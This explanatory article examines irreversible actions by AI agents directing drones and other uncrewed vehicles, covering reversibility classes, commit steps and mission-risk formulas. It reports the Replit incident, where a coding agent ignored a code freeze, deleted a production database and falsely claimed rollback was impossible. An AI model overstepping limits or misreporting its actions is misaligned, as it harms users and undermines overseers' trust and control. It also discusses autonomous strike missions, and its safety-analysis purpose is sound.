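# Irreversible actions and recoverable errors in uncrewed vehicles controlled by AI agents

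## AI agents, uncrewed vehicles and errors that can be undone

An uncrewed vehicle is an aircraft, boat, submarine or ground vehicle with nobody aboard, steered by software or by a person at a distance. In the 2020s developers began to let AI agents direct such vehicles. An AI agent is a program in which a trained model, usually a large language model of the kind behind chatbots, chooses actions and carries them out through other software. When an agent makes a mistake in office work or programming, someone can often repair it by restoring a deleted file or running the program again. An agent directing a vehicle can also cause events that nobody can undo, such as a weapon release, a crash or a detonation. The people who design, buy or approve such a system have to decide which steps of a mission the agent may take alone, and that decision depends heavily on which of its errors someone could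 repair.

### The agent loop

Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an AI agent works in a repeated cycle called the agent loop. The model receives information about the situation, chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. Its input is text and sometimes images, including the user's instructions, a record of earlier steps and the latest output from its tools. The action is usually a text command in a fixed format, which ordinary software executes. On a drone mission, one turn of the loop might start with a camera image and a position report and produce a command to fly 200 metres north. The next turn would start with the camera's view from the new position.

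An agent's early errors affect its later steps because each turn builds on the one before. For this reason, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue in *Designing for Doubt* that agents should pause when they lack the information or authority to go on. If an agent makes an unverified assumption at its second step, later steps rely on it, and the agent may end up acting on a series of inferences that nobody has checked against the facts. Unlike a chatbot's false statement, which a reader can notice and discard, an agent's mistake changes a record or sends a payment, and the change outlasts the conversation. An early action that nobody can reverse also limits which corrections are possible later, so the harm it does includes the effects of everything that follows from it.

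The same paper cites a failure from a catalogue by Microsoft's AI Red Team, a group that attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses. A user asks an agent to "get rid of" one record, but the agent misreads the request and tells the underlying software to delete the entire database table, which it does. Agents also typically proceed without alerting anyone or logging what they did not know, so a supervisor has no obvious moment to step in.

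### Planner and controller

A small multirotor drone stays level because a flight controller, an onboard computer running conventional software, reads motion sensors and corrects the speed of each motor, typically hundreds of times a second. Large language models are too slow for that work, so designers use them to plan where the vehicle should go and what it should do there. The model sends each decision to the controller as a command, for example a position, a height and a speed, and the controller works out the motor or steering movements. The controller may enforce limits of its own, such as a maximum height, but it will carry out a bad plan that stays within them.

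The Fury Orchestrator from Scout AI (2026), a defence start-up in Sunnyvale, California, separates planning from low-level vehicle control. It reads each vehicle's technical documentation and writes commands in JSON, a structured text format, for that vehicle's API, the set of commands its own software accepts. New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* explains that one planner can therefore direct machines from different manufacturers without replacing their flight controllers and drive systems, whose low-level code keeps each machine stable.

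Fury uses a vision-language-action model. According to Flaherty in *Swarm control*, such a model takes in video of a robot's surroundings and a written instruction, and outputs commands for the robot. Developers start with a model that already handles images and text, then train it further on recordings that match spoken or written instructions with camera footage and vehicle data.

An AI agent can plan routes without controlling a weapon or a moving vehicle. In the ASCEND project at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, three language-model agents planned drone flights together: a manager ran the team, a researcher looked up information, and a mission planner drew the route. In one test, the agents had to plan a flight from Biggs Airfield in Texas to the Rio Grande, along the river for seven miles and back. They found the most direct route that avoided no-fly zones and stayed within the height limits.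 They produced only a route on a map, so if it had crossed restricted airspace, anyone who noticed before take-off could easily have had it redrawn.

### The Fury demonstration

Scout AI's demonstration, which the company made public on 18 February 2026, went all the way from a commander's order to an explosion. It used one ground vehicle and several drones in central California. The commander gave the objective in ordinary English through the company's command interface. Such orders name a goal and leave the movements to the software. New Atlas gives the example "find the red vehicle", as opposed to an instruction to move forward ten metres.

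TechSpot, drawing partly on reporting by *Wired*, describes two tiers of model. One with more than 100 billion parameters (values set during training, whose count is a rough measure of a model's size) planned the mission and delegated parts of it to models of around 10 billion parameters on the ground vehicle and the drones. Each of these smaller models ran as an agent and sent commands to its machine's drive or flight software. The ground vehicle followed a dirt road to its waypoint and released the drones to search. When one identified the target, an unarmed truck, Fury redirected the supporting vehicles and set the order of the next actions itself. One drone flew into the truck and detonated its charge on impact. Another kept watch and supplied a report, according to NextGen Defense, whose account follows the company's film.

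A human approved the plan after Fury had drawn it up and before Fury began to execute it, according to Scout AI. The company describes a human operator as "in the loop for supervision" for the rest of the mission. TechSpot reports that the strike sequence ran without real-time human intervention, and the company's later funding announcement, which Intelligence Community News carried, called the mission "fully autonomous". These accounts are consistent if the supervisor watched but never acted. But Fury could still adjust the plan after the approval, and the drone had not yet identified the truck. The commander had approved an attack on a target, and software later decided which object in the camera's view was that target. Neither Scout AI nor TechSpot mentions a second approval between the sighting and the detonation.

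It is also unclear which model gave the final authorization to detonate. TechEBlog attributes the explosive release to the smaller models, while TechSpot writes that the drone "received computational clearance" to detonate, which suggests that permission came from elsewhere in the system. The difference could matter because smaller models are generally less capable. Daniel Stabile, who worked on ASCEND, first tried a small, cheap model for mission planning and could not get it to work at all. The models on Fury's vehicles had a narrower job, so his experience is only weak evidence about them.

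The demonstration is weak evidence of reliability, because Scout AI staged it and published the film, and one success gives no failure rate. The company estimated that the system needed at least another year of development before deployment. It also says that it designed the software to respect rules of engagement and international law, but Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor and former Pentagon official, told reporters that it is difficult to verify that models of this kind behave reliably. The film does show that an agent loop can go from an English sentence to a destroyed truck with a single human approval.

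### A deletion that somebody could undo

Seven months earlier, in July 2025, a software agent took an action that looked just as irreversible. On Replit's platform, a user describes an application in ordinary English and an agent writes and runs the code. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, had spent nine days building an application this way. According to SaaStr, when database queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands on the production database, which holds live data. It deleted 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

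Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, a period during which nothing may change, and had given eleven warnings in capital letters. The freeze was only an instruction in a conversation, and the platform could not enforce it. Lemkin had also not realised that development work and the live service shared one database.

*An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the agent told Lemkin that rollback, which returns an application to an earlier saved state, would not work, and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Both statements were false. The accounts agree that the data was recovered but differ on the method. Lemkin wrote in a post of 18 July, reproduced by LatestLY, that "the rollback did work". Nolan reports that he recovered the data manually, and SFist (2025) reports that Replit confirmed a restoration from backup. Replit attributed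 the false answer to hallucination, in which a model generates a plausible statement with no basis in fact.

The data came back because of work that engineers had done before the accident. *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025), written for Neon, which supplies Replit's databases, describes the system. Each checkpoint records the state of the code and the database together. Neon keeps a history of changes to the data, typically for up to seven days, and can open a branch, a working version of the database as it stood at a chosen moment, without copying everything. To roll back, Replit replaces the current database with that branch. The post was written in May 2025, two months before the deletion, so it shows that the means of recovery existed but cannot confirm that Lemkin's data was recovered in exactly this way.

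The Stack quotes Replit's quick-start guide as stating that a rollback also reverts database changes. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backup and rollback. Replit gave it that access on 1 August, according to the company's changelog, *August 1, 2025* (2025).

If nobody had kept that history, the same command against the same database would have been permanent. Recovery also has a time limit. According to *Data recovery*, a later Replit help page, customers on the Core plan get seven days of history for a production database, and those on the Pro and Teams plans get 28. A customer who discovers a deletion on the tenth day can therefore reverse it on Pro but not on Core. Restoring the database also doesn't restore the application's code, which the customer has to roll back separately. To judge whether a command's effects are reversible, people therefore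 need to know what backups exist and how soon somebody is likely to notice, as well as what the command does.

The agent misjudged whether its own action was reversible. It said the action was permanent when it was not, and SaaStr writes that this false answer nearly prevented the recovery. The opposite error would be worse on a vehicle, where an agent that mistook a permanent step for a reversible one might act with too little care. Designers therefore have reason to decide before the mission which steps are permanent, rather than leave the model to judge during it.

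Replit's main fix was to separate the development and production databases and, by default, keep the agent out of the production one. Lemkin had told the agent to leave the live data alone, but it could still reach that data until Replit made this change.

### Recoverable errors and irreversible actions

No backup restores a truck after a charge has gone off. The two cases call for terms that keep the quality of a decision apart from the permanence of its effects:

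- A recoverable error is a wrong step whose effects somebody can still remove or make good before the mission ends. The Replit deletion was one. So is a flight to the wrong waypoint, if the drone has enough battery left to turn round and finish its task.
- A compensable action is one that nobody can exactly undo but whose effects somebody can make acceptable at a cost. A ground vehicle that flattens a farmer's fence has done something compensable if the farmer will take payment for a new one.
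- An irreversible action is one whose effect on the world nobody can undo or adequately compensate, whether or not it was the right action.
- A commit step is the step that carries a mission past a point of no return, the last moment at which some available action still prevents the permanent outcome.

These working definitions are coarser than theorists' formal classes of reversibility, and they concern effects that matter to somebody. Every flight uses up battery charge, for example, and although recharging does not return the cells to exactly their earlier state, it replaces the charge.

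The commit step often comes well before anything visible happens. In the Fury demonstration, the permanent outcome was the explosion. If the drone would have obeyed an order to break off until the last second of its approach, the commit step fell in that second. If nothing could have recalled or diverted the drone after it left the ground vehicle, the commit step was the launch. Scout AI advertises Fury as able to work with degraded communications, and a vehicle that loses its link to the operator may pass its point of no return earlier than anyone planned.

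The words "whether or not it was the right action" are included because a correct strike is exactly as irreversible as a mistaken one. Had the truck in California belonged to a passer-by, the charge would have wrecked it in the same way. Permanence does not make an action wrong, and for some missions a permanent effect is the whole purpose. But when an irreversible action is wrong, a later turn of the loop can no longer repair the mistake. A designer knows before a mission that a detonation is permanent and can treat that step differently from the start, even though nobody can know then whether the agent will pick the right truck.

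Irreversible actions raise two questions. The first is how they change the way errors accumulate. An agent that misreads a map early in a mission may notice, correct itself and arrive no worse off, but if it reaches a commit step before correcting the misreading, a recoverable error becomes a permanent loss. The danger therefore depends on how often the agent errs, how often a person or system catches the error, and where in the mission the commit steps fall. The second question is which steps a designer should withhold from the agent, as Replit withheld the production database, even if the mission is then slower or sometimes fails because the agent lacks a permission.

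## Sorting mission steps by whether they can be undone

A designer who wants to withhold certain mission steps from an agent must first list every command the agent can issue, such as setting a new waypoint, moving a camera or releasing a weapon. For each one, the designer records what the command changes, which later action would undo the change, who could take that action, and until when. One command may need several entries. For example, landing at base and landing in a distant field call the same software function, but only landing at base leaves the drone where its crew can recharge it.

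Three papers from 2026 offer classes for such a list. The schemes are meant for software agents that send emails and change databases, so each needs some adjustment to fit a vehicle.

### Four classes of action

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort actions by their effect on the world outside the agent:

- Idempotent actions leave the world unchanged. Reading a file is their example, and a drone's equivalent is reading a map.
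- Reversible actions have an exact inverse. An agent can delete a file it has just created, and a drone can switch off a camera it has just switched on.
- Compensable actions are the kind already introduced, which someone can make good at a cost, as when a traveller cancels a ticket for a fee. A flight to the wrong waypoint usually belongs here, because the drone can fly back but has spent the charge.
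- Irreversible actions have much the same meaning as before. A settled payment is one example and a weapon release is another.

"Idempotent" is a slightly misleading name for the first class. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, so deleting a file qualifies even though it has an effect. "No effect" is a safer label for a mission list.

The paper also separates the agent's beliefs from the state of the world. The beliefs are the text the model works from, including everything it has concluded so far. Someone can always restore an earlier version by deleting the later text. The state of the world is harder to restore. Suppose an agent mistakes a tractor for a military truck and flies towards it. An operator can delete the mistake from the agent's context, and the model will then plan as if the mistake had never happened. But the drone is still two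 kilometres closer to the tractor, with less charge, and the driver may have heard it.

Zhai and his co-authors then prove that a better planner cannot remove the penalty for an irreversible action. They consider a user who changes the instructions partway through a task, so that an action the agent has already taken conflicts with the new ones. If that action had no effect, the agent has nothing to undo. If it was reversible, the agent must perform the inverse action. If it was compensable, the agent must compensate for it, which by definition carries some penalty. If it was irreversible, the conflicting effect remains and nobody can fully satisfy the new instructions. None of these four cases depends on the quality of the planner, so a more capable model faces the same penalties.

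The proof is short because each case follows directly from the definition of its class. It cannot show that an action has been put in the right class, and it applies only to actions that have already happened. Before the action, a better planner can help by picking the right truck. The paper itself recommends rearranging work so that irreversible steps come later.

When instructions change, their software finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with them, goes back to the point just before it, compensates for what followed and plans again. They ran this method and several alternatives 1,008 times on simulated office tasks of 12 to 15 steps, such as planning an event, with the model DeepSeek-V3 as the agent. A second language model scored the results from 1 to 5. The method averaged 3.07 and a complete restart averaged 3.17, a difference that could be due to chance,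 but the method discarded only 0.78 finished steps per run, compared with 11.41 for the restart. Each change of instructions contradicted a compensable action, so the results provide little evidence about irreversible ones.

Zhai and colleagues also propose a reversibility ratio, the share of a task's tools that have no effect or an exact inverse. It is a poor guide for an armed vehicle because it doesn't measure how often the agent uses each tool. A drone with 19 reversible commands and one weapon-release command has a ratio of 0.95 whether the agent releases a weapon once or never. The paper uses the ratio to derive a minimum number of actions per task that can't be exactly undone, but that minimum holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often.

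### Conditions for exact restoration

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses five levels. R0 to R2 correspond roughly to the no-effect, reversible and compensable classes. R3 covers effects that are hard to undo because recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort. R4 covers effects that nobody can recall or compensate for. The paper suggests a permission for each level: the agent acts alone at R0, acts and then notifies someone at R1, asks or draws on a pre-approved budget at R2, asks every time at R3, and never acts autonomously at R4.

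An action qualifies as R1 only if it meets three conditions. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever restores that state must already have the authority to do so without anyone else's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The Replit database deletion met the first condition, because Neon had kept a history. Whether it met the second depends on whether the agent or Lemkin was to restore the data. The third is the hardest for vehicles to meet, because a drone that returns to its exact earlier position may already have been seen by a sentry.

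The paper applies its levels to 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. It places 333 at R0 and 115 at R4. The classifier gave the expected answer in all 738 checks, but those answers came from the same rules the classifier uses, so the result shows only that the software follows its rules.

Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148. An AI had proposed 139 of those ratings, which Sufi approved in batches. Only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the registry, though according to the paper this is neither an accuracy figure nor a measure of agreement between independent reviewers. Of the rest, 67 were higher than the registry's and six were lower, so when the review changed a rating, it usually moved the action closer to irreversible. Some differences came from assumptions about who might have seen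 a change and who could repair it. People classifying drone commands would have to make the same assumptions, and they should write them down beside each class.

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether recovery worked. In all eight trials where a person edited a file after the agent did, restoring the saved copy erased that person's edits. The documented way to undo a commit in Git, a system that tracks versions of code, lost the record of an unfinished merge. Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in only some browsers. These cases were chosen to probe weak points, so they don't give a general failure rate, but they show that the same command can belong to different classes in different circumstances.

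A further test replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs and counted where a gate built on the levels would have paused the agent. The gate would have caught the harmful action in all 29 attacks where one could be identified, while a simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes would have caught 18. All 11 extra catches depended on treating web retrieval as a possible leak. A replay also cannot show what an agent would have done after the pause.

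The scheme fits vehicles badly in two ways. It places changes of physical state at R3, so an agent that followed it literally would ask permission for every waypoint. It also classifies each command assuming it will work as requested. Landing then looks easy to undo, because the vehicle can take off again, but a failed landing is a crash. A mission list therefore needs an extra column for the worst permanent effect of each command if it goes wrong.

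### A score for a whole sequence

A mission is a sequence of commands that share one battery and one airframe. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores how reversible a sequence is, from 0 to 1. Before an agent changes anything, the software checks a hand-written table for actions that would undo the change. In the paper's tests, an exact inverse scored 1, a compensating action with a small loss scored 0.855, and an irreversible action scored 0. A sequence takes the score of its least reversible step, and the software blocks any call that scores below 0.80. Averaging the scores would give a sequence of nine perfectly reversible steps and one irreversible step 0.9, enough to pass, even though its lowest score is 0.

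The team tested the gate on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, using six models and attempting 150 runs for each combination of model and company. The average reward, a measure of task success, rose in 8 of the 18 combinations. Four models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on airline tasks, while the two that had scored best without the gate scored lower with it. In the shop, the gate often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers are entitled to request, and gpt-oss-120B's average reward fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

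Reward does not measure how much harm the gate prevented. In a separate test on airline tasks, a version of the gate that refused nearly every change raised reward by 0.087, about the same as the full version's 0.080. Kang and colleagues therefore have no evidence yet that their scoring works better than refusing almost everything.

In mission planning, the minimum rule is mainly useful for scoring parts of a mission. Every complete strike mission scores 0 because it contains a weapon release. A designer learns more by scoring the stretches between commit steps, where the agent may have room to act alone. The rule also fails to detect when individually reversible steps add up to something irreversible. If a drone flies outwards one minute at a time, each leg is easy to reverse, but after enough of them the drone no longer has the battery charge to return.

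### What a moving vehicle adds

Unlike most software agents, an agent flying a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop and wait, because the aircraft has to keep moving to stay in the air. When the agent issues no command, the aircraft continues on its last one. At 20 metres per second, it flies 60 metres if the model takes three seconds to respond. "No new command" should therefore be listed separately for each phase of the mission, since it may be harmless for a minute over open sea but cause a crash in a valley. A multirotor drone can hover and a ground vehicle can park, but hovering drains the battery and a parked vehicle is easier to find.

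*Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that control robots, also notes that a failed physical action can alter objects, wear out tools and use up supplies without leaving a complete record of what changed. The robot cannot reload an earlier state of the world, so it has to recover from the current one.

A vehicle's supplies include energy, position and surprise. When a drone circles a building for a better view and returns to its starting point, nothing has changed on a map, but the battery is lower, the target may have driven off, and the people inside may have heard the motor. A crew can recharge the battery later, but nobody can restore lost surprise. Many steps that look reversible on a map are therefore compensable at best, and compensating for them uses energy that the drone may need to correct a later error.

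An agent might be able to work all this out in flight, but few benchmarks test whether it can. Chen and colleagues examined 64 benchmarks and found only five that explicitly assess whether a system can anticipate the effects of its actions, and three that assess whether it can verify the outcome.

### Points of no return that nobody sees

The roboticists Thierry Fraichard and Hajime Asama introduced the term "inevitable collision state" for a condition in which a vehicle will hit something whatever it does next. The vehicle may still be undamaged and some distance from the obstacle. Whether it is in such a state depends on its speed as well as its position. A drone flying towards a wall ten metres away can still avoid it at walking pace, but not at motorway speed.

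For a vehicle that can only brake, the stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/2a

where v is the speed, t the delay before braking starts and a the deceleration. Take a multirotor flying at 15 metres per second that can slow by 5 metres per second every second. Braking alone takes 22.5 metres. If its camera first shows a wall 30 metres ahead, a flight controller that reacts in a tenth of a second stops the drone in 24 metres. An agent that needs a full second uses up 15 metres before the drone starts to slow, and the drone hits the wall at about 31 kilometres per hour. With the agent in charge of braking, the drone had passed its point of no return before the wall came into view, which is a good reason to leave the braking to the controller.

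A collision is inevitable only if swerving and climbing would also fail, so the formula is sufficient only where there is no room to do either. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot brake to a halt, so it has to turn away. At 20 metres per second and a bank of 45 degrees, its turning circle has a radius of about 41 metres, and each second of delay adds 20 metres to the distance it needs.

A battery can carry a drone past a point of no return much more quietly. The charge a drone needs to get home is

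B = cD/(v − w) + L

where c is the charge it uses per minute, D the distance to base, v its airspeed, w the headwind on the way back and L the charge it needs for landing. Suppose a drone flies at 20 metres per second, uses 1.5% of its battery per minute and needs 5% to land, with a wind of 5 metres per second blowing away from base. From 18 kilometres out, the flight home takes 20 minutes and the drone needs 35%.

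If the drone has 50% left at that distance and continues outwards, each further minute uses 1.5 percentage points of charge and adds 2.5 points to the charge needed for the return flight. The spare 15 points are gone after three minutes and 45 seconds, when the drone is 23.6 kilometres from base. The battery indicator then reads 44%, enough for almost another half hour in the air, and the camera image has not changed.

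An agent that ignores the wind can miss the moment when the drone must turn back. If the drone flies on to a point 27 kilometres out, it arrives with 41% of its battery left. The agent would conclude that this is enough, because the return trip would take about 39% in still air, but it takes 50% against the actual wind.

### A strike mission in 40 steps

In an invented mission that combines these ideas, an agent directs a reusable fixed-wing drone in 40 steps, each one turn of the agent loop. The drone carries one unguided bomb and has a radio link to an operator. The battery and wind are the ones just described.

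| Phase | Steps | What the agent does | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 1–5 | Reads the order and the maps, draws a route | No effect or reversible |
| Launch | 6–8 | Checks the systems, starts the motor, takes off | Compensable: the drone can land again for some charge |
| Transit | 9–14 | Flies six legs to a search area 18 km from base | Compensable while the drone can still get home |
| Search | 15–22 | Searches the first area; at step 20 leaves for a second, 27 km from base | Compensable up to step 20, which is a commit step |
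| Identification | 23–26 | Compares camera images with the description of the target | Compensable: uses charge and perhaps surprise |
| Arming | 27–28 | Takes up position and arms the bomb | Reversible if the agent can make the bomb safe again |
| Release | 29–30 | Checks the aim; at step 30 releases the bomb | Step 30 is a commit step |
| Assessment | 31–33 | Films the result and reports it | Compensable: a wrong report needs a correction |
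| Return | 34–40 | Flies towards base; at step 38 chooses a forced-landing site; lands | Step 38 is a commit step |

Step 20 takes the drone beyond return range. This may be a sound decision if the first area was empty and the operator accepts that the drone will land elsewhere. The drone passes the physical point of no return almost four minutes into the leg, but if the agent sends the whole leg as one command and doesn't check again until arrival, step 20 is its last chance to decide otherwise. The loss is compensable if the drone lands in friendly territory, where a crew can collect it by truck, but in hostile territory the other side may collect it first.

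Step 30 releases the bomb. If the agent has picked the wrong vehicle, it probably did so during identification, in steps 23 to 26. A second look could have corrected that error at any time before step 30, but nothing can correct it afterwards. The identification steps therefore need close attention even though each of them can be undone.

Step 38 is easy to overlook because the strike is over by then. After ten minutes over the second area, the drone has 26% of its charge left, enough to fly about 12.6 kilometres and land. It will therefore come down more than 14 kilometres short of base. Once it has descended towards a field, it lacks the charge to climb away and reach another. If the agent has mistaken a sports ground for an empty meadow, people may be standing where the drone lands.

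Arming some munitions starts a single-use battery, which makes the step irreversible. Arming any munition also means that a crash can cause an explosion, so the worst outcome of an ordinary flying error is much worse between steps 28 and 30.

### One-way drones without a link

A one-way attack drone destroys itself at the target, so its mission has no assessment or return phase, and the impact replaces the weapon release. If the drone has no radio link, launch may be the last point at which a human can intervene, as it may have been in the Fury demonstration.

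That changes the class of several earlier steps. On the reusable drone, launch is compensable, and an error in the target description stays recoverable until step 30. On a one-way drone without a link, the operators can correct the description only before launch. Jamming can put a drone that normally has a link in the same position, so a designer should classify the steps again, assuming the link has failed.

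### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

A drone of this kind appears to have killed three people in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reported for *The New York Times* that Russian operators had programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station and, once nearby, choose its exact target itself, most likely propane tanks. It hit a wall and exploded. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

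Ukrainian reports from the day of the attack confirm it. РБК-Україна's *Росія вдарила по заправці у Запоріжжі, є загиблі і поранені* reported two dead and nine wounded, before the death toll rose to three. Шподарева (2026), in *До двох зросла кількість загиблих внаслідок удару Росії по АЗС у Запоріжжі*, quoted the head of the regional administration as saying that the drone had struck the grounds of the station and damaged cars. The later account differs slightly, saying that the drone failed to get round a building near the station, but both place the explosion at or beside the station.

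The evidence that no human was steering is more indirect. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found that the drones had cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars, but no antennas. Ukrainian officials said that the module from the fatal strike was unencrypted. It held images of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code showing which kinds of objects the drone was trained to attack.

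These findings come from Ukrainian officials and experts, who belong to one side of the war. Nvidia confirmed that the *Times* photographs showed its module, but they were taken of two other drones, which had not exploded. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026), Meduza and The Insider all relay the *Times* investigation, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Still, the missing antennas and the radio silence make remote control by radio unlikely.

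Nothing in these accounts suggests that the drone ran a language model. One Ukrainian expert described it to Kramer as a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects. The sorting method still applies because it depends on what a vehicle can do and who can stop it, not on the kind of model controlling it.

If the investigators are right that the drone had no link to its operators, the operators' last chance to stop it was at launch. None of the reports states this outright, but it follows if the operators could not reach the drone afterwards. Ukrainian air defences could still have shot it down. Its own software could perhaps have turned it away until shortly before the wall, but none of the accounts mentions a function for breaking off an attack. The point of no return therefore depends on the party, and a mission list should record which party each one applies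 to. In earlier drones that use AI only for the final approach, Kramer explains, a human pilot selects the target first, so the human decision comes after someone has seen it.

The drone apparently hit the wall while it was still trying to reach the petrol station, so a better check on its choice of target might not have prevented the deaths. Because it carried a live charge, an ordinary navigation error killed three people. Reaching the station might have been no better, since an explosion among the propane tanks there could also have killed people. The operators had chosen the station before launching the drone, and the launch would have been the irreversible step on a list for this mission.

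## Calculating mission risk when some errors are permanent

A list of commit steps shows where a mission can go permanently wrong, but a designer also needs to know how likely that is.

### Steps that must all be right

In the simplest model, a mission has N steps, the agent errs at each one with probability p, no step affects any other, and a single error ruins the mission. The chance of success is

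(1 − p)ᴺ

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) uses this formula to show how quickly even a low error rate per step reduces the chance of an error-free run. An agent that gets 99% of steps right has slightly less than an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. If the agent in the 40-step strike mission errs at 2% of steps, it completes 44.6% of missions without an error (0.98⁴⁰).

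The paper uses the formula only as a baseline because it ignores the possibility that an agent recovers from an error, or that one error changes the chance of the next. The formula also gives aiming a camera badly the same weight as aiming a bomb badly.

### Repair and its ceiling

Let s be the probability that the agent, a person or other software repairs a recoverable error in time. A recoverable step then ruins the mission only if the agent errs and nobody repairs the error, which happens with probability p(1 − s). An error at an irreversible step always counts in full. For n recoverable steps and m irreversible ones, the chance of success is

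(1 − p(1 − s))ⁿ × (1 − p)ᵐ

The strike mission has 37 recoverable steps and three commit steps: leaving for the second search area (irreversible if the drone would come down in hostile territory), releasing the bomb and choosing a forced-landing site. With p at 2%, the results are:

| Repair probability s | No unrepaired error in the 37 recoverable steps | No error in the 3 commit steps | Mission succeeds |
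|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.4% | 94.1% | 44.6% |
| 0.9 | 92.9% | 94.1% | 87.4% |
| 0.99 | 99.3% | 94.1% | 93.4% |
| 1 | 100% | 94.1% | 94.1% |

Repairing nine errors in ten almost doubles the success rate. After that, better repair adds little, because the success rate cannot exceed (1 − p)ᵐ, which is 94.1% here. That limit can rise only if there are fewer commit steps or fewer errors at those steps.

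Suppose the designer cuts the error rate at the three commit steps to 0.1% and leaves the other 37 at 2%. The chance of a permanent error at a commit step falls from 5.9% to 0.3%. With s at 0.9, the success rate rises from 87.4% to 92.6%. Keeping the drone within return range would also help, because it removes two of the three commit steps and leaves only the 2% risk at the bomb release.

An average error rate can hide most of the danger. If an agent has a 10% chance of error at each of three commit steps and a 1.35% chance at each of the other 37, its average over the 40 steps is still 2%, but its chance of making at least one permanent error is 27.1%. A test that reports only the average would give this agent the same score as one with a 2% error rate at every step.

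There is some evidence that damage is uneven in practice. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), models worked on documents over many rounds, and 80–98% of the lost quality came from sudden failures that cost at least ten points in one round. In *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues propose a formula of the same shape as the one above for text that a language model writes. It assigns a high error rate to a few key tokens (words or parts of words) and a low one to the rest, so the accuracy of a long text depends mainly on those few tokens. They assembled the formula from other researchers' findings and have not fitted it to data. Their key tokens are also the difficult ones, whereas a commit step can be easy to carry out, since releasing a bomb may take a single command.

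### Unfinished missions and permanent harm

The success rate counts a drone that came home early and a drone that bombed the wrong truck equally as failures. To distinguish such outcomes, Wang and colleagues define safe termination separately from task completion. An agent terminates safely when it stops or hands over to a person in a permitted way, so stopping can preserve safety even though it prevents completion.

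To separate the two in the strike mission, suppose that whenever nobody can repair an error, someone at least notices it and calls the mission off before the next commit step. The order of the steps now matters, because a mission that ends at step 12 never reaches the bomb release. With p at 2% everywhere, the outcomes are:

| Repair probability s | Succeeds | Called off | Permanent error at a commit step |
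|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.6% | 52.0% | 3.4% |
| 0.9 | 87.4% | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| 1 | 94.1% | 0% | 5.9% |

An agent that is better at repairing recoverable errors is more likely to make a permanent one here, because more of its missions reach the commit steps. An agent that gives up easily rarely bombs anything, whether correctly or by mistake. A buyer who compares agents only by completed missions would prefer the one with perfect repair and might not notice that it causes more permanent harm per launch.

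Calling off a mission can also cause harm. Of the 7.0% in the middle row, 3.3 percentage points are missions called off after step 20, when the drone no longer has enough charge to fly home.

These figures also assume that someone notices every unrepaired error. If an error goes unnoticed, the agent carries it to the next commit step.

### How an old error becomes permanent

A low error rate at a commit step does not protect against earlier mistakes. If the agent misreads the target description at step 4, it can release the bomb without error at step 30 and still destroy the wrong vehicle.

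Wang and colleagues describe an execution as being in one of three states: clean, contaminated (the agent is acting on an earlier error) or irreversibly failed. The table gives the chance of moving from each state to each of the others in one step.

| From | To clean | To contaminated | To failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 − q | q | 0 |
| Contaminated | r | 1 − r − b | b |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

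Here q is the error rate, r is the recovery rate and b is the chance that contamination turns into irreversible failure. The paper plots the model with q = 0.03 and b = 0.05 and labels the curves as computed illustrations, not empirical results. About 10% of runs avoid irreversible failure for 100 steps without recovery, compared with about 60% when r = 0.25.

In this model a contaminated run can fail irreversibly at any step. In the strike mission, lasting harm comes mainly at the three commit steps, so b can be set to zero between them. Let xₖ be the chance that the mission is contaminated after k steps. It is contaminated after the next step if it already was and nobody repaired the error, or if it was clean and the agent erred:

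xₖ₊₁ = xₖ(1 − r) + (1 − xₖ)q

For a mission that starts clean, this gives

xₖ = q/(q + r) × (1 − (1 − q − r)ᵏ)

With q at 3%, the chance of contamination grows as follows:

| Recovery rate r | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 30 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.1% | 26.3% | 59.9% | 95.2% |
| 0.05 | 12.8% | 21.2% | 34.4% | 37.5% |
| 0.25 | 8.6% | 10.3% | 10.7% | 10.7% |

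With a recovery rate of 0.25, contamination levels off after about ten steps, because repairs then keep pace with new errors, so the next commit step is hardly more dangerous in a long mission than in a short one. With a rate of 0.05, the agent is contaminated about a third of the time when it reaches a commit step at step 30.

Some errors don't affect every commit step. A wrong belief about the landing field, for example, has no effect on the choice of target. If half of the contaminated missions at r = 0.25 have an error about the target, 5.4% of bombs would fall on the wrong object even if the agent never made an error at the release step. That is far more than the 0.1% error rate the designer worked to achieve for that step. To lower the 5.4% figure, the designer needs either faster recovery during the earlier steps or a gate just before the release that can detect old errors.

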